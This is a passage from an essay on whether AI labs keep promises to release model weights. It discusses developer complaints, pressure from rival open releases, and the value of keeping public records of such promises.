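Developers have sometimes persuaded a lab to change the terms of a release by complaining. In June 2024, Stability AI published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under a licence that many users found restrictive and confusing. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, temporarily banned models based on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. About three weeks after the release, Stability AI issued a new licence that made the model free for businesses with less than $1 million in annual revenue.

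That complaint was specific, and Stability AI could resolve it by rewriting a document. Civitai also controlled a site where Stability AI wanted people to share its models. Users who have asked Musk for Grok 3 have had less success.

Rival releases may have more influence. Altman's remark about the wrong side of history came soon after DeepSeek released R1, and OpenAI promised an open model two months later. Alibaba promised the weights of Qwen3.8 three days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The timing suggests that both companies were responding to rivals, but labs prepare such releases well in advance, so both may have decided earlier.

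Competition may push a lab to keep its openness promise because it can reduce the gain from withholding the flagship. In the invented example from earlier, a lab gained 8 by withholding its flagship and 5 by releasing it. If a rival gives away an equally good model, some customers will leave, and the gain from withholding might fall to 4. The lab would then do better by releasing its flagship, whether or not it cared about its promise.

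Competition from open models does not always lead a lab to release its own weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and twelve days later Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights, although Alibaba's own charts showed Kimi K3.1 well ahead on Terminal-Bench. Competition can even discourage openness. In 2025, Zuckerberg worried that releasing very large models would mainly help Meta's competitors.

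Public records of promises might also help, because a lab risks less embarrassment if everyone has forgotten what it said. Few people seem to remember that Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen2.5-Max. Hugging Face's countdown to Kimi K3 was a kind of record, but Moonshot had already set the date, so there is no sign that the page affected the release. Clear cases of such a record affecting a release are hard to find.

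Still, such a record would take little work to keep. A useful entry would include the lab's exact words, a saved copy of the page, the deadline, any licence the lab named, and what it eventually released. The record could also help someone who wanted to sue, such as a developer, by showing what the lab had promised and when it was due. Musk had no document that clearly set out the terms of his gifts, and the jury found that he had waited too long to sue.
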